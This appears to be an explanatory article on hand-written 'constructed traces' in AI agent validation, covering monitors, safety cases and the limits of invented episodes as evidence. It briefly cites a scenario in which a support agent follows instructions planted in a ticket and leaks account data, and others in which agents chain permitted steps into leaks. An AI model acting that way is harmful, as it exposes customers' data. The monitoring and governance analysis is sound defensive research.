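# Constructed trajectory traces in the validation of AI agents, and the limits of synthetic evidence in safety assurance

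## Agents, trajectories and the kinds of evidence about them

Validating an AI agent means gathering evidence that an AI system which acts over many steps will behave acceptably where people intend to use it. Engineers run the agent in test environments, and companies study logs of its use. Researchers also sometimes write an episode by hand, step by step, to show how a failure could unfold and which safety rule would have stopped it. This is called a constructed trace. It looks much like a log, and a hurried reader can mistake it for one, so it is important to distinguish it from other kinds of evidence.

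### What an agent is

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. A system that reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and pays the money back is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question from memory is not. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, identifies three properties that matter for testing. An agent keeps some state from one step to the next. It acts on things outside itself, for example by calling a tool or handing work to another agent. Its relevant behaviour is the course of the whole episode, including when it stops and when it asks for help.

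An agent combines a language model with a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. Strictly, changing either one produces a new agent to test.

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its states, actions and recorded information in one episode. Trajectories can be long. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), an agent repairing a reported fault in a software project often takes more than 40 steps. An agent working through a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of calls to other software.

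### How the parts can pass while the whole fails

Engineers usually test software components separately and then test the interfaces between them. With an agent, this approach can miss failures that are not properties of any single tool. Mirto and colleagues observe that a test suite can exercise every tool the agent may call and still miss a wrong order of calls, an unsafe intermediate state or a failed recovery from an error.

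Their notation makes the gap easy to see. Each step $t$ of a trajectory is a triple $(s_t, a_t, m_t)$. The state $s_t$ covers whatever is relevant in the system and its surroundings at that moment, including facts the agent cannot observe. The action $a_t$ is what the agent does: a tool call, a message, a handover to a person, a decision to stop. The recorded information $m_t$ holds the notes that let someone reconstruct the step later, such as which tool ran, at what time, and how old its data were. The whole trajectory is then

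$$\tau = ((s_0, a_0, m_0), \ldots, (s_T, a_T, m_T)).$$

An invented household example has two steps, so $T = 1$. At nine in the morning, someone asks an assistant to book a dentist's appointment for Tuesday afternoon.

| $t$ | State $s_t$ | Action $a_t$ | Recorded information $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The request has arrived; the live calendar has a school meeting at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, entered an hour ago | Look up Tuesday in the calendar | Calendar tool, 9:00; the tool returned a copy saved the evening before |
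| 1 | The saved copy shows 3 p.m. as free; the live calendar does not | Book the dentist for 3 p.m. | Booking tool, 9:01; the surgery confirmed |

The calendar tool returned a well-formed page. The booking tool booked the hour it received, and a message telling the owner about the appointment would be accurate. Each part would pass a test on its own, yet the owner is now double-booked. Finding the defect requires reading $m_0$, which shows that the copy was old, together with $a_1$, which relied on that copy. The medical trace that Mirto and colleagues construct has the same structure, with laboratory results in place of the calendar.

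An episode of two steps is easy to check by eye. Huo and colleagues warn that in a long episode, one piece of bad reasoning near the start can affect every later step and show only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the problem. In their example, an agent misreads an instruction in its first step and builds on the misreading, unnoticed, until it is stuck in an infinite loop.

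The agent's closing message is weak evidence of any of this. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an episode from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A good outcome does not show that the agent acted carefully, either. If the school meeting had been on Wednesday, the assistant would have booked a good appointment while being just as careless.

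Less of this is new than the literature on agents sometimes implies. Mirto and colleagues grant that classical testing never assumed that sound parts make a sound system, and that engineers of vehicles and industrial plant have long dealt with feedback, timing and out-of-date readings. They think agents make the problem worse in three ways. First, nobody can list in advance all the acceptable trajectories of a system that plans as it goes. Second, the agent's tools come with descriptions in ordinary language, which serve as contracts but have no formal specification and can change without notice. Third, because memory carries over, the same request may lead to a different trajectory next month.

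An agent's behaviour also varies between attempts at the same task. Anthropic calculates that if an agent succeeds on three attempts in four, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75 cubed, or about 42 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Any one trajectory, real or written, is therefore one of many paths the agent could have taken.

### Monitors, rates and safety cases

A monitor is a check that reads a trajectory and can flag a step for review, escalate it to a person or block it. The household assistant might have a monitor that blocks any booking based on a calendar copy more than ten minutes old. The ten-minute limit is a policy threshold, the value at which the monitor's rule triggers, and someone has to choose it. Data on how often people edit their calendars could inform the choice but cannot determine how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one double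 booking.

A failure rate is the share of episodes or actions that fail in real use, and it means little without its unit and population. One double booking per thousand requests is a different claim from one per thousand calendar lookups, and either may hold for retired users but not for parents of small children. Safety engineers for self-driving cars face the same choice of unit. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can count failures per trip or traffic scenario, or per mile or hour of driving, and that the choice determines which statistical model applies and which data to collect. The population matters just as much. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a railway system that detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999 percent.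 This means at most one miss per million people in the operating environment the engineers had in mind, but the figure may not hold on a line with different weather or lighting.

The operational profile describes the population as a probability distribution over the situations a system meets in actual use. The idea comes from conventional software. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), Musa, at AT&T Bell Labs, defined the profile as a quantitative account of how a system will be used. Musa recalls in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that the original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect that realism. A list of situations an agent should handle, such as "bookings, cancellations and reminders", is not a profile because it lacks frequencies. A profile could start with the facts that, for example, 70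 percent of requests are reminders and one booking in fifty follows a calendar change within the past day.

All of these may be used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces six decades of the practice, most prominently in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors. The British defence standard on safety cases, quoted in the Ministry of Defence guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies nearly the same wording to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers have taken up the idea cautiously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases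 an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Under ASEMS, a safety case can include factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information. It could therefore include a constructed trace without breaking any rule, but it is hard to say which claim in the argument the trace would support.

### Four kinds of evidence

Kinds of evidence about an agent differ in who or what produced the agent's actions and in who chose the situation in which it acted. The table lists them in order, starting with the kind furthest from real use, and uses the household assistant as the example.

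| Kind of evidence | Who or what produced the actions | Who chose the situation | For the household assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed trace | An author, in writing | The same author | The double booking told above |
| Executed synthetic episode | A real agent | A tester, or a program the tester set up | The assistant runs on a made-up calendar with a late change planted in it |
| Replayed real traffic | A new model, responding afresh | Past users, in conversation with an earlier model | The new model answers last month's booking requests |
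| Field data | The agent in service | Users and circumstances | Logs of the bookings the assistant made for its owners |

The kinds of evidence are ordered by distance, not by merit. An author can describe a failure before anyone has built an agent that might fail that way. Field data arrive only after the agent is in use, when a failure may already have hurt someone.

An author writes a constructed trace without running an agent. The name can mislead, because developers ordinarily use "trace" for a log of something that happened. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading*, for example, defines a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. To avoid this confusion, Mirto and colleagues label their case studies as constructed and state that the studies are not empirical evidence. A sceptic can check the database for a reservation made by a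 real flight-booking agent, but a constructed trace has no such record to check because its author wrote the outcome.

A language model can also write the trajectories, which makes the boundary less sharp. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour that relies on machine-written trajectories containing the user's turns, the agent's turns and the tools' replies. Automatic checks discard trajectories with missing steps or invalid tool names, and a second model confirms that the content of each one matches its safety label. Most hand-written examples receive far less quality control. But the actions are still generated text, and the agent that a monitor will later watch took none of them. These trajectories therefore belong with constructed traces on the question of who acted, regardless of how many a program produces.

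An executed synthetic episode puts a real agent into a setting that someone invented or altered. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses a program to generate scenarios, runs agents built on 12 different models in them, and has an automated judge label the results. It then locates the earliest unsafe decision or tool call in 170 episodes that the judge had labelled unsafe. In tests of conversational agents, a second language model often plays the customer. Because the agent really acts, an executed episode can include behaviour the tester had not thought of, whereas a constructed trace contains only what its author put there. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

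Much of the published research uses simulated environments. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 175 did so, while 54 used a real environment. Even those 54 may not contain field data, since a researcher can set an artificial task on a real website.

Replayed traffic draws its situations from real users' requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply, a method they call deployment simulation. Replay is less faithful for agents than for chat because a new agent may call a tool that the old one never called. Running the new agent on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, so in their agent experiments another language model supplied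 the tools' replies. The request is then real but part of the environment is simulated, which makes the evidence somewhat more like that from an executed synthetic episode.

Field data are records of an agent's behaviour in actual use. The episodes come from the operational profile itself rather than from a tester's choices. The records can still be partial. When Williams and colleagues measured how often released models misbehaved, they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among other traffic, so their production rates best describe the conversations that remained. A person or model also has to decide which recorded episodes count as failures. Despite these limits, established safety practice expects field data once a system is in service. Under ASEMS, for example, safety case reports present data on how often safety-relevant events occur in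 operation. Few such data exist yet for AI agents, and Mirto and colleagues found that evidence from deployed agents at the level of whole trajectories is scarce in medicine and elsewhere.

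## How a constructed trace is written

Mirto and colleagues include three constructed traces in their survey, one each for a patient recovering from surgery, an industrial motor drive with an electrical fault, and a highway in fog. Each trace has six steps in the notation $(s_t, a_t, m_t)$ and lists the monitor that would catch each error beside the step where it occurs.

The traces illustrate the five dimensions into which the survey sorts validation problems. The behavioural dimension covers whether an agent acts competently and consistently, and the safety dimension covers whether it stays within acceptable risk. Temporal problems arise when information goes out of date. Regulatory problems arise when a reviewer cannot reconstruct what the agent did or why. Multi-agent problems arise when the agent works badly with other software or with people.

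### The medical trace, step by step

The agent in the medical trace supports patients after an operation. It reads their messages, looks up their records, drafts advice and passes tasks to the nurses.

| Step | What happens | What is wrong | Monitor and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A patient reports a new symptom after surgery; the agent opens a session | Nothing yet | None |
| 1 | The agent retrieves the chart and laboratory results; the renal panel is 105 minutes old | The limit for decisions about medication is 60 minutes | Temporal: the freshness check blocks the agent until it has a newer panel |
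| 2 | The agent classifies the symptom as routine discomfort; in a replay with the message reworded, it chooses a different class | The same complaint leads to different triage | Behavioural: the consistency check flags the step |
| 3 | The agent drafts advice on changing the medication and does not alert clinical staff | The patient's condition calls for a clinician | Safety: the escalation rule sends the case to staff |
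| 4 | The agent logs the episode as resolved, with no link from the advice to the chart data behind it | Nobody can reconstruct the reason for the advice | Regulatory: the completeness audit flags the record |
| 5 | A follow-up task enters the nurses' queue at low priority and misses the shift handover | The agent and the ward are out of step | Multi-agent: the handoff monitor escalates the delay |

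A renal panel is a set of blood tests that show how well the kidneys work. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a change in their function can make an ordinary dose too high. The monitor calculates the panel's age by subtracting the panel's timestamp, which $m_1$ contains, from the time of the decision. Mirto and colleagues call this age the evidence freshness interval.

Step 2 contains two runs of the agent. In a single episode, the patient sends one message and the agent classifies it once, so the log would show nothing odd. The inconsistency appears only if someone reruns the step with different wording and compares the results. Even then, the comparison doesn't show which classification is right.

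Mirto and colleagues call step 3 clinically dangerous. They name neither the symptom nor the drug, and they give no laboratory values. A doctor could not judge from the trace whether the patient needed a clinician. Both the patient and the need are invented.

Every component could pass its own tests, as with the household assistant's double booking. The first monitor responds at step 1, before the dangerous advice at step 3, so Mirto and colleagues also conclude that checking whole trajectories can stop a bad episode in time.

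The trace supports that lesson less well than it first appears. The block at step 1 lasts only until a newer panel arrives. The agent then carries on, and the fresh panel does not make it alert a clinician. In their comparison of the three cases, Mirto and colleagues concede that the agent would fail to escalate even with a fresh panel. The freshness check therefore only delays the dangerous step, so preventing it depends on the escalation rule at step 3.

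### The rows after a block

The monitor blocks the agent at step 1, but the table continues for four more steps. Mirto and colleagues explain in the caption that rows after a block or an escalation are counterfactual. These rows show what would happen if nobody enforced the intervention, so that readers can see which other monitors would respond. An earlier version of the survey printed the same rows without this explanation, so a reader could have thought the agent actually took those steps after the monitor blocked it.

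Under the trace's rules, the episode pauses at step 1, so most of the table describes events that the first monitor was meant to block. The episode could reach step 5 only if the hospital enforced neither the block nor the later escalation.

The trace does not record why the hospital failed to enforce them, and the reason matters. If a nurse overrode the freshness warning because the laboratory was slow, the other monitors would still be running and could respond as the table shows. But if the monitoring software had crashed, the later monitors would probably be silent too. The counterfactual rows show several layers of protection only if we assume that one monitor can fail without the others.

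In the highway trace, by contrast, the rows after an escalation show what the agent does while it waits for a person to respond. This complication is realistic because handing a case to someone does not by itself stop the agent. Mirto and colleagues note elsewhere in the survey that any intervention needs both authority and a latency budget, which is the delay the situation allows.

### What differs in the industrial and highway traces

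In the industrial trace, several cooperating agents help engineers set up and repair a motor drive. The drive reports an intermittent overcurrent fault. At step 1, a tool returns a stored copy of the drive's settings from before a recent firmware update, and a version check flags it. At step 2, a replay of the same fault produces a different order of tool calls, in which the agent recommends changing the settings before checking the version of its data. A second monitor flags this.

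A flag does not stop the agent, which at step 3 recommends raising the current limit and restarting the drive. This would take the machine outside the range that is safe under the new firmware. A check on the safe operating range blocks the recommendation. In the remaining rows, which are counterfactual, a duplicate restart command goes out through a second channel, and an operator accepts a suggestion that nobody can later trace to its data.

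In this trace, the agent makes its unsafe recommendation because it is working from the old settings. The medical trace also opens with out-of-date information, but its dangerous step has a separate cause.

The highway trace starts with a safety signal. An agent watches a road through cameras and roadside sensors as fog comes down. At step 1 its perception becomes less certain, and a monitor detects that the images are out-of-distribution, meaning they no longer resemble the conditions for which engineers validated the system. Because unfamiliar images are not in themselves a hazard, the monitor flags the scene for human review. Meanwhile the agent classifies an obstruction as low-priority debris, although in replay it classifies a nearly identical scene as a hazard. It then delays action based on an outdated map. A handover to the road's infrastructure service runs late, and when someone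 finally intervenes, nobody can replay the inputs behind the earlier decision.

| Trace | First signal | Response | Does the first defect cause the later harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Temporal: old laboratory panel | Block | No; the agent would fail to escalate anyway |
| Industrial | Temporal: settings from before the update | Flag | Yes; the unsafe recommendation follows from them |
| Highway | Safety: unfamiliar images in fog | Escalate | Unclear; fog may explain the misreading, and the trace ends without an accident |

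The monitor blocks the old laboratory panel in the medical trace, which does not cause the harm, but only flags the old drive settings in the industrial trace, which do. If the version check had blocked the agent at step 1, the unsafe recommendation would not have appeared. An engineer might have good reasons for the milder response, such as not wanting to halt work every time a stored copy is slightly old. But this pattern did not come from a real agent or plant, because Mirto and colleagues assigned a response to each signal and could have assigned others.

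### The recipe

For each of the three traces, the author takes a mechanism that other researchers have documented, invents a combination of defects around it, chooses the thresholds, and assigns each defect to a monitor.

The mechanism behind the industrial trace is concept drift, in which a learned model becomes less accurate because the process it models has changed. Mirto and colleagues cite two studies of drift in industrial settings, but acknowledge that neither concerns agents and that both use synthetic data or public benchmarks. The trace's setting comes from a separate system in which specialised agents help to commission drives. Its developers tested it on synthetic scenarios and left its safety risks to future work. The highway trace departs further from its source, a system that describes driving scenes and writes accident reports. Mirto and colleagues say that using it to flag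 hazards is their own extension.

The combination of events is invented. Nobody reported a session in which a stored copy from before a firmware update led to an unsafe recommendation and then to a duplicate restart. Each event is plausible on its own, and drift research makes the first more plausible, but this does not show how often the events occur together, or whether they ever have.

The writer next sets the thresholds. The medical trace needs a limit on the age of laboratory data, and Mirto and colleagues set it at 60 minutes as an example. They also chose the panel's age, and if they had made it 55 minutes, the first monitor would have reported nothing.

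The traces are unusually tidy because of the scheme they illustrate. Step 0 is always clean, and each of the next five steps contains one defect, each from a different one of the five dimensions. A real session that went wrong might contain four pieces of stale data and no coordination problem, and it might also contain long stretches in which nothing happened.

That spread also limits what anyone can conclude from them. Mirto and colleagues write that checks on any single dimension of the industrial episode would have caught one defect and missed the episode. Such checks would catch one defect because Mirto and colleagues gave each dimension one defect. But it is doubtful, even within the story, that they would all miss the episode. A plant that checked only safety would have blocked the unsafe recommendation at step 3, and the next two rows describe what happens if nobody enforces that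 block.

### What the medical source tested

The medical trace relies most heavily on one study. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four public chatbots, mostly between September and December 2024. Physicians judged the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They rated 5 percent of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unsafe, and about 13 percent of those from GPT-4o and from Llama. These models are now two years old, and Draelos and colleagues expected the proportions to change as developers updated their chatbots.

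None of the chatbots acted as an agent. Each received only the text of a question, and the physicians judged a single reply. The chatbots had no chart to retrieve and no nurse to alert. The questions came from search-engine suggestions on primary care topics such as infant fever and heavy periods, whereas the trace concerns a surgical patient under a hospital's care. The study therefore provides no evidence for the stale panel at step 1, the incomplete record at step 4 or the missed handover at step 5. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that they added the stale panel themselves.

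The study bears on step 3 only through examples. The physicians did not count failure to escalate as its own fault, but marked replies for faults such as being unsafe or lacking important information or questions about the patient's history. Some of the replies that Draelos and colleagues describe are clearly failures to escalate, though. When asked what to do about a suicidal child, Llama did not recommend going to the emergency room if the child confirmed being actively suicidal. Gemini's advice on what to do after a miscarriage left out the signs that call for emergency care. These replies show that chatbots have failed to send people to urgent help, but not how often this happens.

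An agent could do better or worse than the chatbots, and only running one would settle which. Mirto and colleagues treat the chatbots' failures as local breakdowns that an agent could amplify as it retrieves data and arranges follow-up. That may be right, since an agent can act on a bad judgment before anyone has read it. But an agent could also avoid some of these failures. The chatbots' most common fault was answering without asking about the patient's history, and Draelos and colleagues think physicians give safer answers partly because they know the patient and can open the medical record. An agent that reads the chart has some of the same advantage.

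The study by Draelos and colleagues is the wrong source for step 2. Mirto and colleagues cite it for the claim that a model's answers depend on wording, but Draelos and colleagues did not test this. They wrote all their questions in correct English and left differences in spelling, dialect and word choice to future work. They mention in their introduction that models are sensitive to wording, but cite other research for this.

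Other sources give better support for the mechanism at step 2. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study of how well language models help ordinary people with medical decisions. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), slight variations in a question led to very different answers. Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, proposed a method that uses machine-generated questions to test whether rephrasing leads to inconsistent or unsafe answers. These sources make the mechanism fairly secure for chatbots, but the trace also assumes that the inconsistency persists when the agent can read the patient's chart.

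### One author for the defect and the monitor

A better citation would make a trace's defects more credible, but it would not change the last column of the table. The same author writes both the defect and the monitor that catches it, so the trace is built on the assumption that the monitor works.

The household assistant's ten-minute limit on calendar copies shows how much freedom an author has in constructing a trace. The limit would have prevented the original double booking. But suppose the calendar tool saved its copy at 8:52 and someone entered the school meeting at 8:55. At 9:01 the copy is nine minutes old, so the monitor raises no alert and the assistant books the dentist over the meeting. An author can make the rule look sensible or useless with a minute's writing, so neither version is evidence about the rule.

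The three published traces contain fifteen defects, and a monitor catches every one. Two quantities describe how well a monitor works: the chance that it responds when a defect is present,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{defect}),$$

and the chance that it responds when nothing is wrong,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no defect}).$$

The author writes an alarm next to every defect, which sets the detection rate to 1. The false-alarm rate is 0 because the only clean steps are the first three, where no monitor responds. These scores would be exceptionally good for a real monitor, which is a reason to read them as part of the story. Measuring either rate requires episodes in which the monitor actually runs and someone establishes, independently of the monitor, whether a defect is present.

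The survey's revisions show how easily the outcomes in a constructed trace can change. In the earlier version of the industrial trace, the monitor at step 3 blocked the agent because too large a share of the session's recommendations had been unsafe. In the current version, that share only triggers an escalation, and a separate check on the safe operating range blocks the agent. At step 2, any difference in the order of tool calls used to count as a defect, but now the order counts only if the agent recommends a change before checking its data. Both revisions are improvements, since a monitor should not have to wait for a rate to rise before blocking a single dangerous action, and two orders of work can be equally safe. But both came from rethinking the rules, and no agent behaved differently between the versions.

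How much the circularity matters depends on the monitor. At step 1 of the medical trace, the monitor compares 105 with 60. A reader can assume with little risk that this comparison will succeed if the record contains the correct timestamp. The remaining uncertainty is about record-keeping, since real hospital systems may not supply accurate timestamps.

The escalation rule at step 3 is much harder to accept without evidence. To apply it, the monitor has to recognise that this patient, with this symptom, needs a clinician, which is the judgment the agent has just got wrong. A monitor that is another language model may make the same mistake, and one that uses a fixed list of warning signs will miss whatever its designers left out. By writing "escalate" in the last column, the author assumes that the monitor can make this judgment, which is the hardest problem in the episode.

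Research on medical chatbots gives some reason to doubt that the problem is easy. Draelos and colleagues report that earlier work by Diekmann and colleagues found a poor correlation between automated quality scores and medical experts' judgments of safety. They also criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, because it penalises an unsafe statement only if clinicians had already listed it for that question. They say there are practically limitless ways to give bad medical advice. The monitor in the trace has to recognise only the one mistake written for it, not the whole range that an escalation monitor would face on a real ward.

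## Why researchers write episodes, and what the episodes can show

A trace cannot show that a monitor works if the same person wrote both the agent's failure and the monitor's alarm. Researchers usually write such traces because they have no record of the episode they want to discuss. They lack a record for various reasons, some of which explain why they invented an episode but don't justify it.

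### Reasons for inventing an episode

In many domains, there are few agents in service to observe. The medical trace takes its setting from work on post-operative nursing support. The developers of that system illustrated it on synthetic patients, so Mirto and colleagues had no ward logs to take from it. That explains the lack of field data but hardly justifies writing the agent's actions by hand, because a researcher can give an invented patient to a real agent. Running the agent takes more work than writing about one, but it would show whether the agent alerts a nurse.

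In other cases the agents exist, but outsiders cannot read their logs. A hospital agent's records would contain patients' details, and a company may not want to publish its agent's mistakes. Poudyal (2026) worked under a similar limit in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, which examined the AI rules of five Western Australian universities using only public documents and left out anything behind a login. Poudyal recorded inaccessible material as a limit on access and did not treat it as proof that a university lacked a procedure. Researchers without agent logs should be just as careful, because secrecy is not evidence that the agents behave well or badly. An outsider may write a trace because the records are closed, but the trace is not a substitute for those records, which someone with access could still check.

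Some failures are too dangerous to provoke on real equipment. For example, nobody should let an agent raise the current limit on a real motor drive past its safe range to test whether a monitor stops it. Other failures are so rare that months of logs might not contain one. An engineer can study both kinds by using a simulated drive and planting rare faults in it. Mirto and colleagues call for programs that generate such rare trajectories, in which memory errors, misused tools and delayed side effects combine over time. A written trace is a reasonable first step towards such a test because it specifies what to simulate. If a good simulation already exists, there is little reason to write a trace instead of running the simulation.

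The best reason to write an episode is that nobody has built the proposed monitor yet. Mirto and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare agents, almost all of which lacked any means of detecting drift. A hospital whose agents have never had a monitor has no logs of how one performed. Designers must also decide what a monitor should do before anyone can build it, and a step-by-step episode is a precise way to describe that behavior. This justification no longer holds once someone has a prototype, because engineers can run it on old logs or in simulated episodes.

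### Invented episodes in recent papers

Several 2026 papers on governing AI rely on invented episodes. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a "policy engine", software that checks each action an agent proposes against an organisation's rules. They say plainly that they present no implementation or experimental results, and they make their case with three scenarios:

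- A customer service agent opens a support ticket in which someone has planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data.
- An agent preparing a report reads customer and financial records, fetches competitors' prices from the web and emails the report outside the company.
- An agent on the advisory side of a financial firm reads data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side, although the firm must keep the two sides' information apart.

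Each step is within the agents' permissions, but the steps together are a violation. Kaptein and colleagues then write policies for these sequences, such as one that requires human approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the organisation.

Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, uses shorter walkthroughs to explain a system of gates, which are checks that an AI system must pass before its developers can move it to the next stage. In one walkthrough, a newly trained model's replies exceed the toxicity limit. The gate blocks the release and restores the last version that passed, and a safety lead has to approve the fix. Catapang introduces the walkthroughs with the words "No empirical claims are made here" and leaves testing to a separate protocol. That protocol fixes the criteria for success in advance to keep researchers from adjusting thresholds after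 seeing the results and making the gates look better than they are. It would measure how often a gate blocks a safe system and how often it lets a risky one through, whereas someone writing a constructed trace chooses both error rates.

Poudyal used 15 invented scenarios, ranging from AI-assisted drafting to an AI system that represents a student in an appeal, to test real university documents. Poudyal checked what each university's documents would require in each scenario, which made 75 cases, and found no complete route to an accountable decision in 55 of them. Because the documents are real, this is a finding about the documents. It does not measure how often universities will face such cases, and another author's 15 scenarios would have produced a different number. Poudyal also coded every case alone, so a second reader might classify some of them differently.

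Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) draw a much bolder conclusion from their case studies in *Think Before You Act*. They report that agents comply more consistently when they reason about the rules than when something outside the agent enforces them. That comparison requires evidence from runs of both kinds of agent, which a written scenario cannot provide, however detailed.

### Illustrative scenarios in design research

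Design science, the branch of research that builds and evaluates artefacts such as models, methods and software, calls such an episode an illustrative scenario. Osei-Bryson (2024), in *A Process for Reviewing Design Science Research Papers to Enhance Content Knowledge*, repeats the usual definition, in which a researcher applies an artefact to a synthetic or real situation to illustrate that it is suitable or useful. The form is common enough that Prat and two co-authors list demonstration among seven typical patterns of evaluation in their analysis of ten years of design science papers in information systems journals.

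The field's methodological guidance classes scenarios as descriptive evaluation, alongside reasoned argument from earlier research. It reserves descriptive methods for especially innovative artefacts that researchers may have no other feasible way to evaluate. That condition covers a monitor that nobody has built, but not an agent that anyone can download and run.

Design researchers also separate demonstrating an artefact from evaluating it. Osei-Bryson describes a six-phase research process in which demonstration is the fourth phase and evaluation the fifth. Under that scheme, Kaptein and colleagues have demonstrated their policy engine on paper but have not yet evaluated it, and they describe their work the same way.

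Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025) complain in *Validity in Design Science* that most validations in the field are unlabelled. Some procedures also address several claims at once, often unstated, so readers cannot tell what the researchers have validated. They recommend stating the claim first and then looking for the kind of evidence that supports claims of that type. A claim that a design feature caused an improvement, for example, needs evidence of causation, often from a randomised experiment. Invented episodes can support several other claims, and a researcher who offers a constructed trace needs to make one of those.

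### What a trace can prove

A constructed episode can show that a rule set would fail to catch the sequence it describes. Anyone who has the rules and the trace can check whether the sequence triggers any rule, and the result holds even if the sequence never occurs. Writing the sequence down does not establish that some agent could carry it out in a real setting, although a single recorded instance would.

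To put this more exactly, let $r_j(\tau)$ be 1 if rule $j$ responds at some point in the trajectory $\tau$, and 0 if it stays silent. A trace $\tau$ exposes a gap when

$$\tau \text{ is unacceptable and } r_j(\tau) = 0 \text{ for every rule } j.$$

The argument needs agreement that the episode is unacceptable, and it needs the complete set of rules, correctly read.

Kaptein and colleagues propose an approval policy. As worded, an external action by a high-risk agent violates it only if no human approval appears among the agent's earlier steps. Suppose such an agent is preparing a quarterly report and asks to email a supplier about a missing invoice. A manager approves, and the agent sends the email. It then reads confidential accounts and emails them to an outside address. The manager's approval is still among the earlier steps, so the policy allows the second email too. Kaptein and colleagues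 note that any approval scheme has to settle which later actions an approval permits, and the trace shows where their own wording leaves this open.

This is a gap in only one policy. Kaptein and colleagues have another that scores any external message by dividing the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has touched by the maximum on the scale. If the accounts rate 3 out of 5, the second email scores 0.6, and the organisation has to decide whether that is high enough to stop it. An author who claims that a whole rule set has a gap must therefore check every rule in it.

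A trace can also reveal that two requirements conflict. This happens when there is a situation $s$ in which no available action $a$ satisfies both:

$$\exists s\ \forall a:\ \neg\,(R_1(s,a) \wedge R_2(s,a)).$$

Suppose one rule forbids the household assistant from booking with a calendar copy more than ten minutes old, and another requires it to complete urgent bookings within five minutes. If an urgent request arrives half an hour into a calendar outage, the assistant cannot obey both. This argument relies on a small empirical assumption, that calendar services can fail for that long. It also assumes that no further rule determines which requirement takes priority.

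Poudyal includes that second premise in the definition of a conflict, which requires directly incompatible provisions with no order of precedence between them. None of the 75 cases met this definition. The most common fault, found in 50 cases, was that the documents named someone responsible without giving adequate criteria or a process for deciding. The absence of conflicts is reassuring about the method, because Poudyal was looking for them in documents that other people had written. By contrast, Mirto and colleagues' traces contain every kind of defect their scheme lists because they put one of each there.

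#### Pairs of traces

Two traces side by side can prove something stronger, because they can rule out a whole class of checks. Every check reads only part of an episode. Call that part $v(\tau)$. If two trajectories satisfy

$$v(\tau) = v(\tau'),$$

then a check that reads nothing else must treat them alike, provided it always gives the same answer to the same input. If one of the two should pass and the other should not, no such check can be right about both, however well someone designs it.

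Kaptein and colleagues' core argument against relying on access control is that it can't distinguish a harmless email from a risky one when the same agent sends both. Access control decides what an agent may do from the agent's identity and the type of action. Suppose an agent reads a public price list and then emails a customer, and on another occasion reads restricted deal data and then emails the same customer. Ordinary access control gives the same answer for both emails, so the firm must either forbid the agent to send email and lose the harmless message, or allow it and risk leaking the deal data. The argument assumes only that the firm wants to send the first email and stop the second, and doesn't depend on how often agents leak deal data.

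The same reasoning applies to checks that read only an agent's output. If the household assistant books the dentist for three o'clock in two episodes, using the live calendar in one and yesterday's unchanged copy in the other, the bookings are identical and only the trajectory reveals the careless one. The premise that the careless booking is a failure is more open to dispute here. Someone who cares only about results could say it was fine, and the trace is not evidence against that view. It shows only that anyone who objects to the carelessness has to look at more than the booking.

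Pairs are also useful for deciding what a log must contain. If the medical agent's log recorded only "renal panel retrieved", a panel ten minutes old and one 105 minutes old would produce the same entry, and an auditor could not tell them apart. The log therefore has to include the panel's own timestamp. Likewise, the record of the manager's approval has to identify the email it covers.

Mirto and colleagues develop the medical trace in roughly this way. They start from the hazard of advice based on outdated data and derive a requirement that medication advice use data no more than 60 minutes old. They attach to this requirement a test scenario, a monitor, and an assurance claim that lapses if the hospital changes the tool's data format or the freshness policy. Used this way, the trace is a design document, and its value depends on whether somebody builds and runs the test.

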